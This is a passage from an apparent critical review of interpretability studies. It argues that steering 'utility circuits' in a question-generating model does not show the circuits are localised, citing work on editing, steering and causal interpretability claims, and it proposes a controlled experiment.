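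This transfer makes it less likely that the steered questions suit only Qwen models. It doesn't strengthen the claim about circuits, because utility depends on which model trains on the data, and Lee and colleagues searched for circuits only in the generator. If the questions help three different student models, it may be because of a general property such as clear wording or correct answers.

### Why better data doesn't identify a circuit

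Unlike the ablation test, the steering test rules out a broken model as the explanation for the change in the questions' scores, since more than 98 percent of the generator's outputs had the required format. But Lee and colleagues searched for edges that affect the choice of an answer letter and then steered a model that was writing questions, which is a different task. They also don't report the utility scores of questions from random-circuit steering, so one can't tell whether the chosen locations caused the change.

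The student's accuracy is even less direct evidence, because steering affects it through the text the student learns from. Any improvement in that text could have the same effect on accuracy, whether or not the steered components produce a utility signal.

Steering can work well at locations with no special connection to the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose activations best predicted whether an answer was truthful. Adding difference-of-means vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, and worked much better than doing the same at random heads. They then trained the best possible intervention for each set of heads. With this training, the random sets often worked as well as the chosen heads, and both came close to fine-tuning across all heads. When they tried 24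 single heads at random, five were just as effective.

They suggest that the chosen heads had an advantage in the first comparison because the same activation statistics determined both the choice of heads and the steering vector. At a head that barely separates true from false answers, the difference between the average activations is mostly noise, so it makes a poor steering vector even if a better one exists. Lee and colleagues also use differences between group averages, so their 0.84-point advantage over a random circuit could simply mean that this method works better at some components than at others.

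Steering can also fail at the right location. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examined wrong plus and minus signs in the mathematics of five models. In all five, late layers determined the sign. Subtracting one direction corrected 13 of 14 held-out errors in integration by parts for Llama-3.3-70B, but the same procedure corrected almost none for Phi-4, which wrote the sign redundantly across about 15 layers. Random directions and other layers had no effect. Failing to steer the utility circuits would therefore not have ruled them out either.

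*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or the best place to intervene. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a control handle, which changes behaviour when manipulated, from a variable that the model itself uses. A steering vector may combine several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. To show that a vector corresponds to an internal variable, the paper asks for evidence such as specific effects and transfer to new kinds of data.

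An experimenter could steer one utility circuit at a time, correct the answer keys of the resulting questions, and then measure the questions' AUM, EL2N and GradAlign. The experiment would also need several sets of control components from the same layers, each steered with separately optimised vectors that change the output as strongly as the circuit's vectors do. If only the EL2N circuit could raise EL2N without changing the other scores as the controls do, then where the model is steered would matter.
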